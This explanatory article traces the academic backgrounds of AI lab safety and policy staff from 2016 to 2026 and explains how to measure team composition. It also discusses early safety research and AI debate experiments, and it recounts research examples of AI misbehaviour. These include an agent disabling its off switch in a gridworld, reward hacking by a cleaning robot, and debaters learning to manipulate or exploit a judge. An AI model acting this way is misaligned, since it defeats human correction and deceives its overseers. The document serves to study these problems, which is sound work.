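# The academic backgrounds of safety and policy staff at AI labs, 2016 to 2026

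## How to tell from outside what safety staff were trained in

Since 2016, the leading AI labs, the companies that train the most capable AI models, have employed safety and policy staff who studied computer science, physics, philosophy, law and many other subjects. A few have no degree. This mix could matter because researchers tend to pick problems they already know how to attack. It could steer a team's research agenda and leave blind spots, which are risks that the lab or outsiders have documented but the lab's published work barely covers. Testing this idea requires knowing who studied what, and the labs don't publish that information.

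Most of the evidence concerns OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, started in San Francisco at the end of 2015 as a nonprofit. DeepMind started in London in 2010 and has belonged to Google since 2014. In April 2023 Google merged it with Google Brain, another of its AI groups (Delaney, Guest and Williams, *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, 2024). A jump in DeepMind's numbers between 2022 and 2024 may therefore just come from counting Google Brain's staff as DeepMind's. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, started in 2021. Seven former OpenAI employees lead it, according to The Week's *Anthropic’s multibillionaire founders* (2026), and its shares now trade publicly.

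A lab's safety team is the staff who mainly work to prevent harm from its models. Some research alignment, which means making an AI system act as its developers or users intend, or interpretability, which means explaining a model's behaviour from its internal workings. Others test models for dangerous abilities, build the filters that catch misuse, or protect the models from theft. The team may also include domain experts, hired for their knowledge of a field related to potential harms, such as biology, explosives or mental health. Anthropic was advertising in July 2026 for analysts of nuclear, chemical and biological harm (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic safety hiring targets nuclear and bio harm*). Policy staff study or influence the rules for AI. They include governance researchers, lawyers and government-affairs officers.

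### Training, role, skill and affiliation

Amanda Askell's job titles reveal little about her training. LLMpeople's *Anthropic*, a page in an anonymous online atlas of AI researchers, describes her as a philosopher who works on alignment and was earlier a research scientist on OpenAI's policy team. Her training background, meaning the field of a person's highest degree or, for someone without a degree, of their main earlier work, is philosophy. Her job role at OpenAI was research scientist, a title that most readers would take for a computer scientist's. Her affiliation, meaning the employer or university that an author names on a paper, was OpenAI then and is now Anthropic. If OpenAI had advertised her post, a job board might well have filed it under "research" and "policy". Such labels are skill tags, which describe what an employer wants someone to be able to do.

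Job titles also indicate different things at different labs. *AI safety researcher career review*, a guide for people who want to enter the field, warns that research roles at DeepMind are likely to require a PhD. Anthropic deliberately blurs the line between researcher and engineer. Its careers page, *Shape how AI meets the world*, tells applicants that the company's engineers do lots of research and its researchers do lots of engineering. The page also says that about half of the technical staff had no earlier experience in machine learning, so a "research engineer" there could have studied almost anything.

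The link between people's degrees and their daily work may be weakening further. In August 2025 Anthropic surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers and interviewed 53 people at length about their use of AI, and found that engineers were succeeding at tasks outside their normal expertise. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that the company's hiring managers now give more weight to autonomy and judgment relative to technical domain expertise. Both findings come from one unusual company studying itself, but if they're right, a physics degree is a weaker guide to someone's daily work in 2026 than it was in 2021.

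### Job postings

Job postings are the easiest evidence to collect in bulk because the labs' hiring pages are public. In *What do frontier AI companies' job postings reveal about their plans?*, Denain and Hutcheson (2026) reviewed open roles at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI in early March 2026 for the research group Epoch AI. Before giving their results, they warn that a posting shows a role a company is trying to fill, not who already works there. A team with 20 open roles could be large and growing, or it might not exist yet. Outsiders also can't tell how many people a posting will bring in, since one listing for a research engineer might lead to one hire, ten, or none.

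Counting job postings can badly distort percentages, because one listing can lead to several hires. If a lab posts one listing for a research engineer and one for a biosecurity analyst, then hires ten engineers and one analyst, biosecurity makes up half of the postings but one eleventh of the hires.

Job postings also show where a company is growing, which can differ a lot from the makeup of its current staff. Denain and Hutcheson found that sales and related work accounted for 31% of Anthropic's open roles and research for only 12%. Later that year, technical employees made up 56% of Anthropic's staff, down from 61%, according to figures from Wilmers and colleagues in a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *Anthropic报告：AI重塑公司用工结构，初级技术岗招聘明显收缩* (2026). "Technical" covers far more than research, so the figures aren't directly comparable. Still, anyone who inferred the current staff from the postings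 would think the company was more focused on sales than it is.

Studies of safety hiring often use the job board of 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice, where each posting carries one or more skill tags. *What 3,654 job postings tell us about talent needs in AI* (2026) uses those tags. A posting can have two or three tags, so the shares add up to well over 100% and can't be read as shares of people. The analyst notes that labs fill many positions without advertising them, and that senior jobs are probably the most underrepresented. Some vacancies are posted twice and some postings cover several vacancies, though the analyst doubts that this changes the results much. The series also has a break, because until mid-2024 the board filed strategy jobs under "operations".

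The 80,000 Hours job board is selective, which is a harder problem for a ten-year record. 80,000 Hours says in *Understanding trends in our AI job postings* that it aims to list only roles that could contribute to a career in reducing the largest risks from AI, that some of its judgments about which roles qualify are surely mistaken, and that it has got better at adding jobs over the years. It lists only safety, policy and security roles from OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and in August 2026 it showed 28 open roles at each. It also tightened its rule for OpenAI partway through the record. A rise in security postings could therefore come from a change at the lab or a change in how the board selects jobs, and you can't tell which from the tags alone.

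Still, job postings cover roles that leave no other public trace. A security engineer may never publish a paper or appear in a press release, in which case the posting is the only evidence that the lab wanted to hire one.

### Papers

Papers name real people at a known date, but they give each author's employer rather than their degree. The *University of Cambridge* page of the LLMpeople atlas includes Alan Karthikesalingam among the people it connects with Google's Gemini models. He is also a practising vascular surgeon in Britain's National Health Service, but a reader who had only his affiliation would class him as a software specialist. Finding an author's degree means looking up their thesis, personal page or public profile, which is slow but often works. For example, the public profile of Adrià Garriga-Alonso, a Google DeepMind safety researcher on the same page, lists a PhD in computer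 science from Cambridge in 2020.

Who appears in the author lists depends on the counting rule. Delaney and colleagues collected 80 safety papers from January 2022 to July 2024, counting a paper if it was on a lab's website or its first author listed the lab as an affiliation. This rule would miss a physicist at OpenAI who was third author on a university's paper, unless OpenAI had also posted the paper. Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025), in *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, split each paper among institutions in proportion to authors, so a paper with four authors, two of them at OpenAI, counts as half a paper for OpenAI. They counted only one affiliation per author, even if the author listed several. OpenAlex, the open database of research papers they used, has no papers from Anthropic, so they had to take those from the company's website.

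Author lists also miss safety staff who don't publish. Delaney and colleagues give several reasons why a lab might not publish safety research, including commercial advantage, national security and the effort of writing a paper. They add that interpretability research is fairly harmless to publish, but some work on defending models against attack is safer unpublished because attackers could learn from it. If so, author lists overstate the share of safety staff who work on interpretability and understate the share who defend models against attack. Anthropic says that all of its papers have engineers as authors, often as first author, so its author lists at least include staff who aren't officially researchers.

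### Announcements and profiles

The training of a lab's leaders is easy to find, but it is a poor guide to the training of its staff. Bilanz's *Die sieben Anthropic-Gründer, die kurz davor stehen, Multimilliardäre zu werden* (2026), a Wall Street Journal story in a Swiss business magazine, counts three people with doctorates and a former journalist among those who led Anthropic from the start. One journalist among seven founders is 14%, but the share of former journalists among all Anthropic staff is unlikely to be that high. Lab announcements also favour prominent people. They name the head of a new team and perhaps one or two hires whom outsiders will recognise, such as a well-known professor, but not rank-and-file engineers.

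Even founders' profiles can omit their field of study. On the recruitment site Welcome to the Jungle, Sam McCandlish's profile lists a Stanford PhD in theoretical physics, but Jared Kaplan's gives a professorship at Johns Hopkins without naming the subject (physics), and Tom Brown's gives only past employers. Announcements do give a firm date for when a lab decided it wanted, say, a philosopher or a psychiatrist.

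### Building a count

A team's composition is the share of its members who come from each training background. Working it out requires combining all of these sources, starting with a decision about who belongs to the team. In spring 2026, Anthropic's *Join our team* listed a "Software Engineer, Safeguards" close to a "Software Engineer, Sandboxing". The safeguards engineer clearly belongs, but the sandboxing engineer may not, because a sandbox is a closed-off environment for running code that is useful for both safety and ordinary products. The group in Anthropic's *Societal Impacts* is also a borderline case. It studies how AI affects people's wellbeing, reasoning and relationships, which is close to AI ethics, the research on fairness, accountability and present social harms that has its own conferences and authors. Excluding this group may remove most of the social scientists from the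 count. The honest approach is to set a narrow and a wide boundary before looking up anyone's degree, and to report the results for both.

The next step is to list the team's members, using author lists, team pages and personal sites. Each name needs a date because people change employers. Fortune (2025), citing a report by the venture capital firm SignalFire, put OpenAI's retention of employees hired over the previous two years at 67%, compared with 78% at DeepMind and 80% at Anthropic. Engineers at OpenAI were eight times more likely to leave for Anthropic than engineers at Anthropic were to leave for OpenAI. An old OpenAI list may therefore include people who now work at Anthropic.

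The coder then gives each person one field. Most cases are simple, but the rest need a rule written down beforehand. Chris Olah, a co-founder of Anthropic known for his interpretability work, has no degree, according to *AI safety researcher career review*. He left university and taught himself by doing machine learning research, so the coder classifies him under that field, based on his main earlier work. Jack Clark, another co-founder, was a reporter at the Register and Bloomberg before he became OpenAI's policy director, and his profile on Welcome to the Jungle lists no degree. A coder with only that page would write "journalism" and would have to change it if a degree turned up.

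When someone has two doctorates, the coder can count only the later one or count the person as half in each field, much as Strauss and colleagues split papers among institutions. Either method is fine if the coder uses it for everyone.

Some people's training will remain unknown, and they won't be a random sample. A doctorate usually leaves a thesis in a library catalogue, but someone who went from a first degree into security work may have left no record. So the count should always include the share of the team it covers, because a count that covers 60% of a team deserves much less trust than one that covers 95%.

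### Shares and the diversity index

A field's share, *p*, is the number of people in that field divided by the number of people coded. The diversity index, 1 − Σ*p*², measures the spread of fields in a single figure, where Σ*p*² is the sum of the squared shares. It equals the chance that two people drawn at random, with replacement, come from different fields. Ecologists use the same formula for species and call it the Gini–Simpson index. The index is 0 if everyone studied the same subject. With *k* fields, its maximum is 1 − 1/*k*, reached when all fields are equally large.

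An invented team of ten has five computer scientists, three physicists, one philosopher and one biologist. The shares are 0.5, 0.3, 0.1 and 0.1. Their squares are 0.25, 0.09, 0.01 and 0.01, which add up to 0.36, so the index is 1 − 0.36 = 0.64. The maximum for four fields is 0.75.

The index depends on who counts as part of the team. If the wide definition adds five software engineers, all with computer science degrees, ten of the fifteen people are computer scientists and the index drops to 0.51. If it instead adds five security staff without degrees, they go under information security, a field new to the team, and the index rises to 0.73. If three of those five have computer science degrees and two have none, the index is 0.65.

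| Invented team | Computer science | Physics | Information security | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The original ten | 50% | 30% | 0% | 0.64 |
| Plus five engineers with computer science degrees | 67% | 20% | 0% | 0.51 |
| Plus five security staff without degrees | 33% | 20% | 33% | 0.73 |
| Plus five security staff, three with computer science degrees | 53% | 20% | 13% | 0.65 |

The index has to be reported alongside the share of staff from each field. In the last row, a third of the team is new and physics has fallen from 30% to 20%, but the index has barely changed. The index also doesn't reflect which fields are present. A team of five philosophers, three biologists, a physicist and a computer scientist would also score 0.64, though one would expect rather different research from them.

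The width of the categories matters just as much. Combining physics and computer science as "technical" lowers the original ten's index from 0.64 to 0.34, though the team is the same. Missing people can also distort the results. If the coder can't trace the philosopher and the biologist, the remaining eight give an index of 0.47, and computer science appears to make up 63% of the team. Its real share could be anything from 50% to 70%, depending on what the missing two studied. In a team of ten, a single hire can also change the index noticeably. Replacing the philosopher with a sixth computer scientist lowers it from 0.64 to 0.54.

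### What anyone has published

As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published data on AI labs' safety or policy staff by field of degree over time. Anthropic tells applicants that about half of its technical staff have PhDs, but doesn't say in which subjects. Wilmers and colleagues, who had access to the company's internal data, track staff by seniority and technical role rather than by degree subject. A chart of OpenAI employees by university puts Stanford well ahead of Berkeley, MIT and Carnegie Mellon, but doesn't show what they studied. Briefly's *New ranking* traces the chart to workforce.ai, a service that analyses online professional profiles.

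The LLMpeople atlas has a roster of 134 Anthropic researchers and sorts people into 41 "fields", but the fields in its *Fields* are topics such as speech models and reasoning models. The 78 people under "Alignment and Safety" are therefore grouped by what they work on rather than what they studied. The atlas's Cambridge page, which lists six people, is almost certainly incomplete. The Council of Economic Advisers' *AI Talent Report* (2025) covers how much AI talent the United States produces, but not the staff of particular labs.

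Olson (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, roughly estimates that the people working on safety at these companies might all fit on one transatlantic flight. That would be a few hundred people, few enough for one person to classify their training by hand, given their names. The closest public attempt is an Anthropic employee's informal tally of the degrees of 24 early technical staff, which covers one lab at one date and doesn't separate safety staff from the rest.

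## The first teams and the call for social scientists, 2016 to 2020

The title pages of two papers are the closest thing to a public staff list for the earliest years. A group led from Google Brain published the first in June 2016, and DeepMind researchers published the second in 2017.

### Fourteen authors

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) described five research problems as ready for experiments. Three of its six authors, Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and Dan Mané, gave Google Brain as their affiliation. Jacob Steinhardt gave Stanford, Paul Christiano gave Berkeley and John Schulman gave OpenAI. Amodei had moved to OpenAI by the end of August 2016, according to a podcast from the Future of Life Institute (2016), a nonprofit concerned with risks from powerful technology. By 2018 Christiano was also publishing from OpenAI.

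The six authors are a weak guide to whom the labs were hiring, since some of them may have been on the paper because they knew each other. Open Philanthropy, a funder with an interest in AI risk, welcomed the paper the week it came out and disclosed that four of the six were its friends and technical advisers.

The second paper, *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017), has the opposite problem. It lists eight authors, all affiliated with DeepMind and one, Tom Everitt, also with the Australian National University. These affiliations don't show what the eight studied, so the team's diversity index could be anywhere from 0, if they all studied the same subject, to 0.875, if each studied a different one.

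Neither paper gives a degree for anyone. Olah has none and is coded under machine learning. Coding each of the other thirteen authors requires a thesis or a personal page, and one coded author out of fourteen is far too few to describe the group's composition. Both papers are full of reinforcement learning (training a system by rewarding it for what it does), but coding the thirteen under computer science on that basis would ruin the data for this question, because a background inferred from a research agenda will always match that agenda.

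### Vases, boxes and off switches

The papers are much better evidence of what these researchers thought safety research was. Amodei and colleagues covered only accidents, which they defined as cases where a designer has an objective in mind but the system produces harmful and unexpected results. They said they strongly supported work on privacy, security, fairness, economics and policy, but they left it out of the paper. In *Bringing Precision to the AI Safety Discussion*, Google's announcement of the paper, Olah (2016) complained that most earlier discussion had been hypothetical and speculative. He wanted to ground the discussion in real machine learning research.

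"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" uses a robot that cleans an office as its running example. The robot might knock over a vase because that's the quickest way across the room (a negative side effect). If its reward depends on seeing no mess, it might switch off its own camera (reward hacking). It should throw away sweet wrappers but keep lost phones, and since it can't ask the owner about every object, it needs a way to learn from very limited human checking (scalable oversight). It shouldn't put a wet mop in an electrical socket while trying out new behaviour (safe exploration). Habits it picked up in an office could be dangerous in a factory (distributional shift).

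The remedies they considered are mostly mathematical. To prevent side effects, a designer could subtract points for any difference between the present state of the world and the starting state, but then the robot would try to stop everyone else from changing anything. The designer could instead compare the world with how it would have looked if the robot had stood still, but a robot carrying a heavy box can't safely just stop. Another option is to limit the robot's influence, using a measure from information theory called empowerment, which is roughly the amount of information that its possible actions can carry into the future. Amodei and colleagues pointed out that this measure can miss large effects, since a button that cuts the power to a million houses has only two settings and so counts as a single bit of influence.

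Leike and colleagues turned problems like these into tests set in gridworlds, which are boards of at most ten by ten squares on which a simulated agent moves up, down, left or right. Each environment has a reward function, which the agent sees, and a hidden performance function, which scores what the designers wanted. If the two functions differ, the environment poses a specification problem, because the designers have asked for the wrong thing. In a robustness problem the functions are the same, so the request is right, but the agent may still fail when conditions change or someone interferes.

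In one environment, the agent has to get through a narrow corridor to a goal worth 50 points, and it loses a point for every step. An off-switch tile in the corridor stops the agent half of the time and holds it there until the episode ends at step 100. A button disables the tile, but reaching it makes the trip longer. If the direct route takes 10 steps, the agent earns 50 − 10 = 40 when it gets through and −100 when the tile stops it, for an average of 0.5 × 40 + 0.5 × (−100) = −30. If the route past the button takes 14 steps, the agent earns 50 − 14 = 36 every time. An agent that maximises its reward will therefore disable the off switch. The hidden score leaves out the episodes in which the tile stops the agent, so on that score the direct route earns 40 to the button route's 36, and an agent does better by leaving the button alone.

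Leike and colleagues ran two standard learning algorithms, A2C and Rainbow, in the environments. Both learned to collect the visible reward quite well but did badly on the hidden score. The researchers had expected this, since neither algorithm had access to the hidden score. The agents also struggled to reach the maximum in the robustness problems, which had no hidden score.

"AI Safety Gridworlds" leaves out interpretability, problems with several agents, formal verification, reward learning and scalable oversight. The team didn't consider these unimportant, according to the paper, but found them harder to specify as gridworlds. By its own account, then, the team's choice of tool narrowed its choice of problems. That isn't quite evidence about the effect of training, because a psychologist would also have had trouble representing human oversight in a gridworld, though a psychologist might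 not have chosen gridworlds in the first place.

*Concrete Problems* has a similar limit. It sorted accidents by where in the technical design of the system things went wrong, so an accident that came from how a hospital or a police force used the system has no obvious place in it. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (2024) matched three of the problems with a real case each and looked for aspects of the case that the framework didn't adequately cover.

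### DeepMind Ethics & Society

DeepMind did recruit from outside the technical fields in these years, but for a separate unit. That unit worked on AI ethics, which hardly overlapped with technical safety problems such as side effects and shutdown. Legassick and Harding (2017) announced it that October in *Why we launched DeepMind Ethics & Society*. They promised interdisciplinary research with experts from the humanities and social sciences, and cited as models Julia Angwin's study of racism in criminal justice algorithms and work by Kate Crawford and Ryan Calo on AI's broader social effects.

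DeepMind's ethics unit had been in preparation for 18 months and had about eight staff and six unpaid outside fellows, Temperton (2017) reported in Wired's *DeepMind's new AI ethics unit is the company's next big move*. DeepMind planned to expand it to around 25 full-time staff within a year. The fellows hadn't signed non-disclosure agreements, according to Telecompaper's *Google's DeepMind starts new, open, ethics unit*, so they could criticise the company publicly.

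Both heads came from outside research laboratories. Sean Legassick was a technology consultant, according to SiliconANGLE's *Following health data controversy, Google's DeepMind forms AI ethics unit* (2017). Verity Harding has a degree in modern history and advised Nick Clegg, then Britain's deputy prime minister, before she ran security policy for Google in Europe, according to her Jesus College, Cambridge profile, *Verity Harding*.

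The fellows are easy to identify because DeepMind publicized them. DeepMind's *2017* (2017), the company's review of the year, names a philosopher, Nick Bostrom, two economists, Diane Coyle and Jeffrey Sachs, the climate change specialist Christiana Figueres, and James Manyika, whom it calls a leading researcher. The sixth was Edward Felten of Princeton, who works on computer science and public affairs. He appears in the New York Post's *Google creates ethics team to stop our future robot overlords* (2017), which also describes Bostrom as a renowned physicist, so a coder who relied on that article would have recorded his field incorrectly. Figueres and Manyika (a senior partner at the consulting firm McKinsey) are described by their careers, and a coder would still have to look up what they studied. Even so, much more is public about the training of the six unpaid fellows than about that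 of the eight paid staff.

In the same review, DeepMind separately described its "established technical safety team", which was developing practical ways to make future systems dependable and keep them under human control. DeepMind also had an older internal ethics board. Co-founder Mustafa Suleyman told Wired that the board dealt with ethical questions about artificial general intelligence, which he thought was 10 to 30 years away. Quartz's *DeepMind now has two ethics groups* noted that the board was still secret.

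Quartz saw no indication that the new unit would examine DeepMind's own work. SiliconANGLE expected the unit to write ethical guidelines for that work, and noted that DeepMind had recently been criticized for its handling of British patients' health records. Either way, the historians and economists were in one group and the people designing tests for agents were in another. A similar division separates researchers who write safety papers from those who write AI ethics papers.

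The unit's later history is less clear. According to Harding's Cambridge profile, she went on to be global head of DeepMind's "Policy and Partnerships" team, a research and engagement unit she had founded to explore the real-world impacts of AI. The launch statement describes Ethics & Society in almost the same words, so DeepMind probably renamed the unit or folded it into its policy work, though the profile doesn't mention the old name. It is also unclear whether the unit ever reached 25 people.

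### The case for social scientists

At OpenAI, the safety researchers themselves called for social scientists. Geoffrey Irving, Christiano and Amodei had been working on safety algorithms through thought experiments and toy mathematical models. Irving recalled in *Preparing for Debate AI with Geoffrey Irving* (2022), an interview on the AI risk podcast AXRP, that the algorithms came to involve machines and people talking problems through, and that little figures on a grid were no longer enough because people do that in language.

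The best known of these algorithms is debate. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed that two AI agents take turns making short statements about a question, after which a human judge decides which of them gave the most true and useful information. The agents can train for this zero-sum game by playing against each other, as Go programs do. The hope is that lying is harder than refuting a lie. If it is, the best strategy is to tell the truth, and the judge can reach correct answers they could not have found alone.

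Irving and colleagues made a mathematical argument for this by analogy with complexity theory, in which debate between perfect players can settle any question in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, however long it takes. But the analogy replaces the human judge with an idealised one. Irving acknowledged in a later interview with the Future of Life Institute that the theory works for a judge who is limited but reliable, and he thought the most important reason for concern was that people are flawed in various ways.

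Irving then wrote a paper about the judge with Amanda Askell, the philosopher, who was on OpenAI's policy team. Irving and Askell (2019), in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, made an argument that comes down to seven steps:

1. Nobody can write human values down as precise rules, so developers have to ask people a great many questions and train a model on the answers.
2. People's answers are unreliable.
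3. Methods like debate could draw better judgments out of people, but they could also amplify people's faults.
4. Which of these happens depends on human psychology, and only experiments can settle it.
5. AI systems can't yet hold a real debate in ordinary language, so they can't take part in the experiments.
6. People can play the AI debaters instead, which leaves an experiment with no machine learning in it.
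7. Most safety researchers have a background in machine learning, which doesn't prepare them to design such an experiment.

In a 2018 talk in London, Askell gave a good example of why the first step is less obvious than it sounds. Pushing someone over while shaking their hand breaks the rule "do not harm someone needlessly", but pushing them to the ground because a car is about to hit them does not. Nearly everyone agrees about both cases, but no one can write out a rule that draws this distinction in every situation a machine might encounter.

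Irving and Askell gave several reasons besides bias for the second step. A question about medical malpractice may require more knowledge of medicine and law than any one person has. Some questions, such as how to design the best transit system, take too much calculation for a human to evaluate. And some answers are right only within a particular community.

The third step matters most. Debate could help a biased judge who is willing to change their mind, because the honest debater can point out the bias. But a judge who enjoys having their prejudices confirmed could do worse, because debaters would win by confirming them. Irving and Askell suspected that debate helps judges above some threshold of ability and harms those below it. They admitted that this was only intuition and that the threshold might vary a lot between questions. If most people are below it for the questions that matter,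 training AI systems by debate would make the systems very good at manipulating people.

The fifth step was true in early 2019 but is clearly false now. The last step has held up better, and it was also an admission that the team lacked relevant experience. Irving told the Future of Life Institute in an interview that no one on the project had experience running human experiments of this kind. He and Askell wrote that they couldn't specify all the experiments they needed because they lacked experience outside machine learning.

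"AI Safety Needs Social Scientists" did see advantages over ordinary social science. A psychologist usually wants to know how people behave in daily life, whereas a lab running debate experiments can pick its judges, train them and dismiss the bad ones. A failed experiment would also be useful, since it would tell the field to try another method while there was still time. One worry was that people might be bad at lying, so that an honest debater would win for a reason that wouldn't apply to a machine.

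### A debate about a dog

Irving and Askell had already built a prototype of the debate. Two debaters look at a photograph of a cat or a dog while a third person, the judge, sees a blank screen. One debater has to tell the truth about which animal it is, and the other has to lie. They can draw rectangles on the picture and describe what is inside, but the judge sees only the outlines. At the end each debater may reveal a single pixel, the only information in the debate that can't be false.

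In the published example, the photograph shows a puppy, and the honest debater, Red, draws a rectangle around a long, floppy ear. Blue marks a smaller area inside it and says it shows a cat's pointed ear. Red agrees that the shape slopes that way, but says that part of the head would be next to a pointed ear, and marks that spot, saying it contains brick. Blue replies that the ear is sticking out from behind some bricks. Red answers that there would then be an edge where the bricks cover the animal, and draws a rectangle over the place. The area is all one colour, and Blue resigns.

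Each lie commits Blue to another claim about a smaller part of the picture. If Blue had continued, the two would have ended up disagreeing about a single pixel, which Red could have revealed. So a judge who checks almost nothing can still find out who is lying, as long as the honest debater keeps steering the argument towards something the judge can check.

The honest debater won most of the informal games, but Irving and Askell didn't trust the result because they had found an easy way for the judge to catch a human liar. The judge can give each debater 15 seconds to name as many details of the picture as possible. The honest debater can read them off the picture, while most people can't invent consistent details of a cat that quickly, though an AI system might be able to. Irving and Askell call behaviour that gives away a human liar a "tell", and a proper experiment has to remove tells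 without removing everything else that helps the judge.

They also tried debates between experts. In the first, about whether two classes in complexity theory, PP and BPP, are probably equal, the judge was a layperson who sat in on the whole debate and believed the liar. Irving, who was the honest debater, told the Future of Life Institute that the judge had misunderstood the question early on and said so little that Irving never noticed. The second debate, about how fast quantum computers can solve a standard logic problem, allowed questions throughout, and all the judges identified the honest debater. Irving and Askell published the second debate only as an example, not as data.

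These trials support their case up to a point. Researchers who ran experiments on people professionally might well have foreseen that a silent judge can misread the question, but the OpenAI group needed only one failed attempt to find that out. Their conditions for a good experiment are harder to meet. The questions need known answers and plausible wrong ones, the debaters must know more than the judge, and there must be enough questions and people for the results to be statistically meaningful. Several of these conditions are hard to meet together. For example, someone who knows enough physics to debate it has usually had little practice in misleading people about it.

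### Whom the labs hired

In the blog post announcing its paper *AI safety needs social scientists* (2019), OpenAI said it was hiring full-time social science researchers and welcomed experimental and social psychologists, cognitive scientists, economists, political scientists, neuroscientists and lawyers. Several OpenAI researchers had helped organise a workshop at Stanford's centre for the behavioural sciences, and they kept meeting regularly with its organisers. In the paper, Irving and Askell couldn't rule out needing tens of thousands of people to judge debates, with many social scientists to supervise the work.

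The call had little visible result. Irving told AXRP that he had hired Beth Barnes at OpenAI to run the human experiment on debate. In the second half of 2019 OpenAI had a "Reflection-Humans" team, which studied how people could get correct answers out of experts without being experts themselves. *Writeup*, by Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, lists the team's main researchers as Barnes, Christiano, Long Ouyang and Irving. Two of the four, Irving and Christiano, had originally proposed debate. The list doesn't show whether the call had brought in a psychologist.

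Irving then moved to DeepMind and took the idea with him. By July 2022 he was leading its scalable alignment team and recruiting for separate research scientist jobs in machine learning and cognitive science, as well as for research engineers and software engineers. He said on AXRP that he already had some collaborators at DeepMind with a cognitive science background and could use more. It is unclear who got the cognitive science job.

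A computational cognitive scientist who had run experiments on thousands of people, and so fitted the role almost exactly, later estimated that there were zero to two such jobs a year in all of AI safety, or at most eight from 2019 to 2022. The scientist thought readers had misunderstood the call, because "social scientists" suggests anthropologists and economists, while the work needed a handful of people with quantitative doctorates who could program, analyse data and talk to machine learning researchers.

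One applicant for DeepMind's job told this cognitive scientist that the early interviews covered neural networks, coding and algorithms, but not research with human subjects. This account is second-hand and concerns one applicant, and later rounds may have been different. But if labs typically screen cognitive scientists for coding first, they will hire the ones who most resemble their existing staff. These hires would add a new field to a count of training backgrounds and raise the diversity index, though the team might still think much as it did before.

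Few of the labs' staff had studied the human side, but that doesn't by itself show that the labs ignored it. The call for social scientists came from inside a lab, and Irving, one of its two authors, was a leading technical researcher. A simpler explanation is that language models improved much faster than the paper had assumed in the fifth step of its argument, which made human stand-ins less necessary. At DeepMind, Irving's group had language models attack other language models to find their faults, and trained a model to support its answers with quotations. He described these projects as pieces of the debate programme, and said in 2022 that he still hadn't built the full system. He later became chief scientist of the UK's AI Safety Institute and then helped to launch a new alignment research organisation, now called Resolution.

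### Human judges since 2022

Researchers eventually ran the experiments, but the first results were poor. Two papers in 2022 found that short debates about reading-comprehension questions didn't make judges more accurate (recounted in Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026, *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*).

*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) came closest to the experiment Irving and Askell had wanted. Two people who had read a long passage debated a hard question about it in front of a judge who hadn't read it. The judge saw only their arguments and the short quotations they chose to reveal. Judges found the truth more reliably with debate than with consultancy, in which they heard a single expert who might be arguing for the wrong answer. The project used skilled debaters. One of its members says in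 a talk, *Empirical Progress on Debate*, that they hired half of New York University's debate team.

In that study's human debates, 46% of the errors came from a slip by the honest debater, which better debaters would make less often. In consultancy, 52% came from the expert hiding relevant evidence, which a better expert would do more effectively. Consistent with this, debate worked better and consultancy worse with humans than with the AI debaters of the time, who were less skilled. These results are encouraging for debate as a method meant for systems cleverer than their judges, although they come from one kind of task.

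By 2025, AI systems were doing the debating and people were judging, as the original proposal had intended. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) describes an experiment in which people judged whether claims about COVID-19 were true or false after either a debate or a consultancy. The AI systems could cite evidence, but the judges had to rely on the arguments alone. The experiment tested debate on a subject many people have strong feelings about, which the dog photograph couldn't do because hardly anyone has strong feelings about a picture they can't see.

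Carro and colleagues recruited 507 people online for the most detailed of these studies. They chose ten scientific and technological subjects that most people know little about, such as supersonic aircraft and mirror life (organisms built from mirror-image molecules), and wrote ten questions about each one. Every question had one true and one false answer. About half the participants started with a correct general belief about their subject, and the other half with a false one. Each person picked an answer, read a debate between two copies of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, and then picked again. Each copy had three turns of up to 100 words.

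| What participants in Carro and colleagues' study did | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| Read a debate, judged alone | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Read a debate, then answered a related question | 50.6% | 58.4% |
| Questioned a single AI consultant | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| Read a debate, then took a majority vote | 43.1% | 62.5% |
| Read a debate, then voted with weight for confidence | 45.8% | 65.3% |

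Only the first row and the two voting rows show a statistically significant change. The 16-point gain in the first row is less impressive than it looks, because that group happened to start ten points below the consultancy group. It finished nine points above it. Lone judges who had read a debate were still wrong more than 40% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing between the two answers.

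Irving and Askell had asked whether people judge better in groups and whether good judges can be told apart from bad ones. Carro and colleagues partly answered both questions. Combining people's separate votes improved accuracy, but having people discuss the debate they had just read did not (63.0% before discussion, 62.2% after). Confidence helped somewhat to identify good judges. Among people who had read a debate, those at least 75% confident afterwards were right 74% of the time, compared with 61% for everyone.

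AI judges benefited less from debate than people did. When the judges were given no prior beliefs, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though that fall could be due to chance. The smallest models tended to lose accuracy. If AI judges benefited as much as people, a lab could replace the human judge with a cheap model and would have less need for staff who study people. Earlier work that Carro and colleagues summarise found that debate helps most when the debaters have information the judge lacks, and that without this advantage it doesn't consistently beat simply asking the judge.

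This evidence doesn't settle the threshold question, because Irving and Askell insisted that judges' performance against the *winning* strategy is what matters, and the debaters in the 2026 study hadn't been trained to win. They had been trained to be truthful, so much so that Carro and colleagues had to order them to keep defending the false side. In earlier work that Carro and colleagues cite, other researchers trained debaters on mathematical problems with a weaker AI judge. Accuracy rose, but the debaters also learned to exploit the judge's mistakes.

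In their paper, Carro and colleagues list no affiliation with OpenAI, DeepMind or Anthropic. Most work at universities and public research institutes in Argentina and Europe, and two list a neuroscience laboratory or a brain institute.

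## Physicists and the turn to large-scale experiments, 2021 to 2023

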